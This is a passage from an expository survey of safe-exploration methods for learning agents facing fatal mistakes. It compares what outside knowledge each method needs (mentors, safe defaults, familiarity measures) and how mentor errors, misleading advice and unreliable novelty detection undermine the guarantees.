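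The algorithm commits only within a trusted distance of the most familiar situation. It divides that region into small cells and stops committing in a cell once even an optimistic estimate of its average reward is negative. The trusted distance is ln T, so in a million rounds with L = 1, no single mistake loses much more than 14 units of reward. For any fixed distribution of situations, regret is sublinear. However, with one feature and ignoring constants, the guarantee beats abstaining forever only in runs of more than 20 million rounds.

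Inside the trusted region, the agent commits until it has evidence of harm. In the fatal case, it would therefore try the untried action in the first round if the situation counted as familiar, and would never try it otherwise. Liaw and Plaut also note that no mistake in their model is completely fatal. A loss of 1,000 ruins a run of 1,000 rounds, but a longer run can make up for it.

### What each method has to know

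The methods differ less in how they calculate than in what someone has to tell them beforehand.

| Method | What it needs from outside | In the fatal case |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse Thompson sampling | Hypotheses or data that include the bad outcome | Tries the action with probability 0.1 per round, as before |
| Conservative bandits | A safe default, its reward, and a limit on the harm in one round | May try it from round 10, or from round 901 if death counts in full |
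| Safe linear Thompson sampling | A safe starting action and a formula linking the harm of different actions | Never tries it |
| Ruin-averse bandits | Past rewards from every arm | Tries it almost at once |
| Catastrophe models | A risk estimate, a safe arm, and a harmless way to test | Finds out in testing |
| Mentee | A safe mentor and a prior that includes the truth | Refuses, but would try it if it thought success likely enough |
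| Kosoy; Plaut and co-authors | A safe mentor, and states that recur or a measure of similarity | Tries it only if the mentor does |
| Liaw and Plaut | A safe way to abstain and a measure of familiarity | Depends on whether the situation counts as familiar |

Every method that reliably protects the agent uses information about an action the agent has not yet tried. This information may be a formula, a simulator's output or a mentor's choice. Changing only the score does not add such information.

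### When the outside knowledge is wrong

Mentors make mistakes, and the guarantees above ensure only that the agent does nearly as well as its mentor. If the mentor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in each round, the probability that it avoids one for 10,000 rounds is 0.37. An agent that copies the mentor perfectly has zero regret but is just as likely to cause a catastrophe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better to avoid an application altogether if no mentor for it is almost always safe.

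Bad advice can also be worse than none. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) includes simulations of Thompson sampling agents that learn from unreliable experts. An expert that chose at random most of the time gave little or no help. A deliberately misleading expert could raise the agents' regret above what it was before they had any advice, because it led them to believe they were in a completely different environment. These agents could still learn after a bad choice, unlike an agent whose mistake is fatal.

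Relying on advice about similar cases is another weak point. Plaut and colleagues describe two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm wide. If the risk of cancer jumps at 3 mm, the spots look nearly identical but need different treatment, and advice about one is dangerous for the other. They answer that a better description of the patient would place the two cases far apart, and that the agent doesn't need to know this description as long as it can tell when a case is unfamiliar. But their proof assumes that it can always tell, and they acknowledge that building a reliable detector is a major open problem. If an agent meets 1,000 unfamiliar situations, its detector misses 1% of them, and each miss has a 10% chance of being fatal, the agent has about a 35% chance of surviving.

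Caution also gives up gains when the untried action is the good one. A learner that never takes it loses 500 over 1,000 rounds. By the Try Everything lemma, such a learner cannot be asymptotically optimal in an environment without a heaven. A mentor who knows the action is good prevents this loss, but for a new drug or an untested machine there may be no such mentor. A mentor who is merely careful will then teach the agent the same caution, and neither will discover what the action does.

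People often learn about such dangers from accidents that stop short of disaster. Plaut and colleagues note that serious food poisoning may make someone more careful about food for years, and that their model does not include this kind of learning. Cohen and colleagues write that parents arrange a child's surroundings so that it can break an arm but not its neck, and that the child is supposed to learn from this which unknown things are too dangerous to investigate. They suggest that artificial agents may need a theory of "parenting" too.
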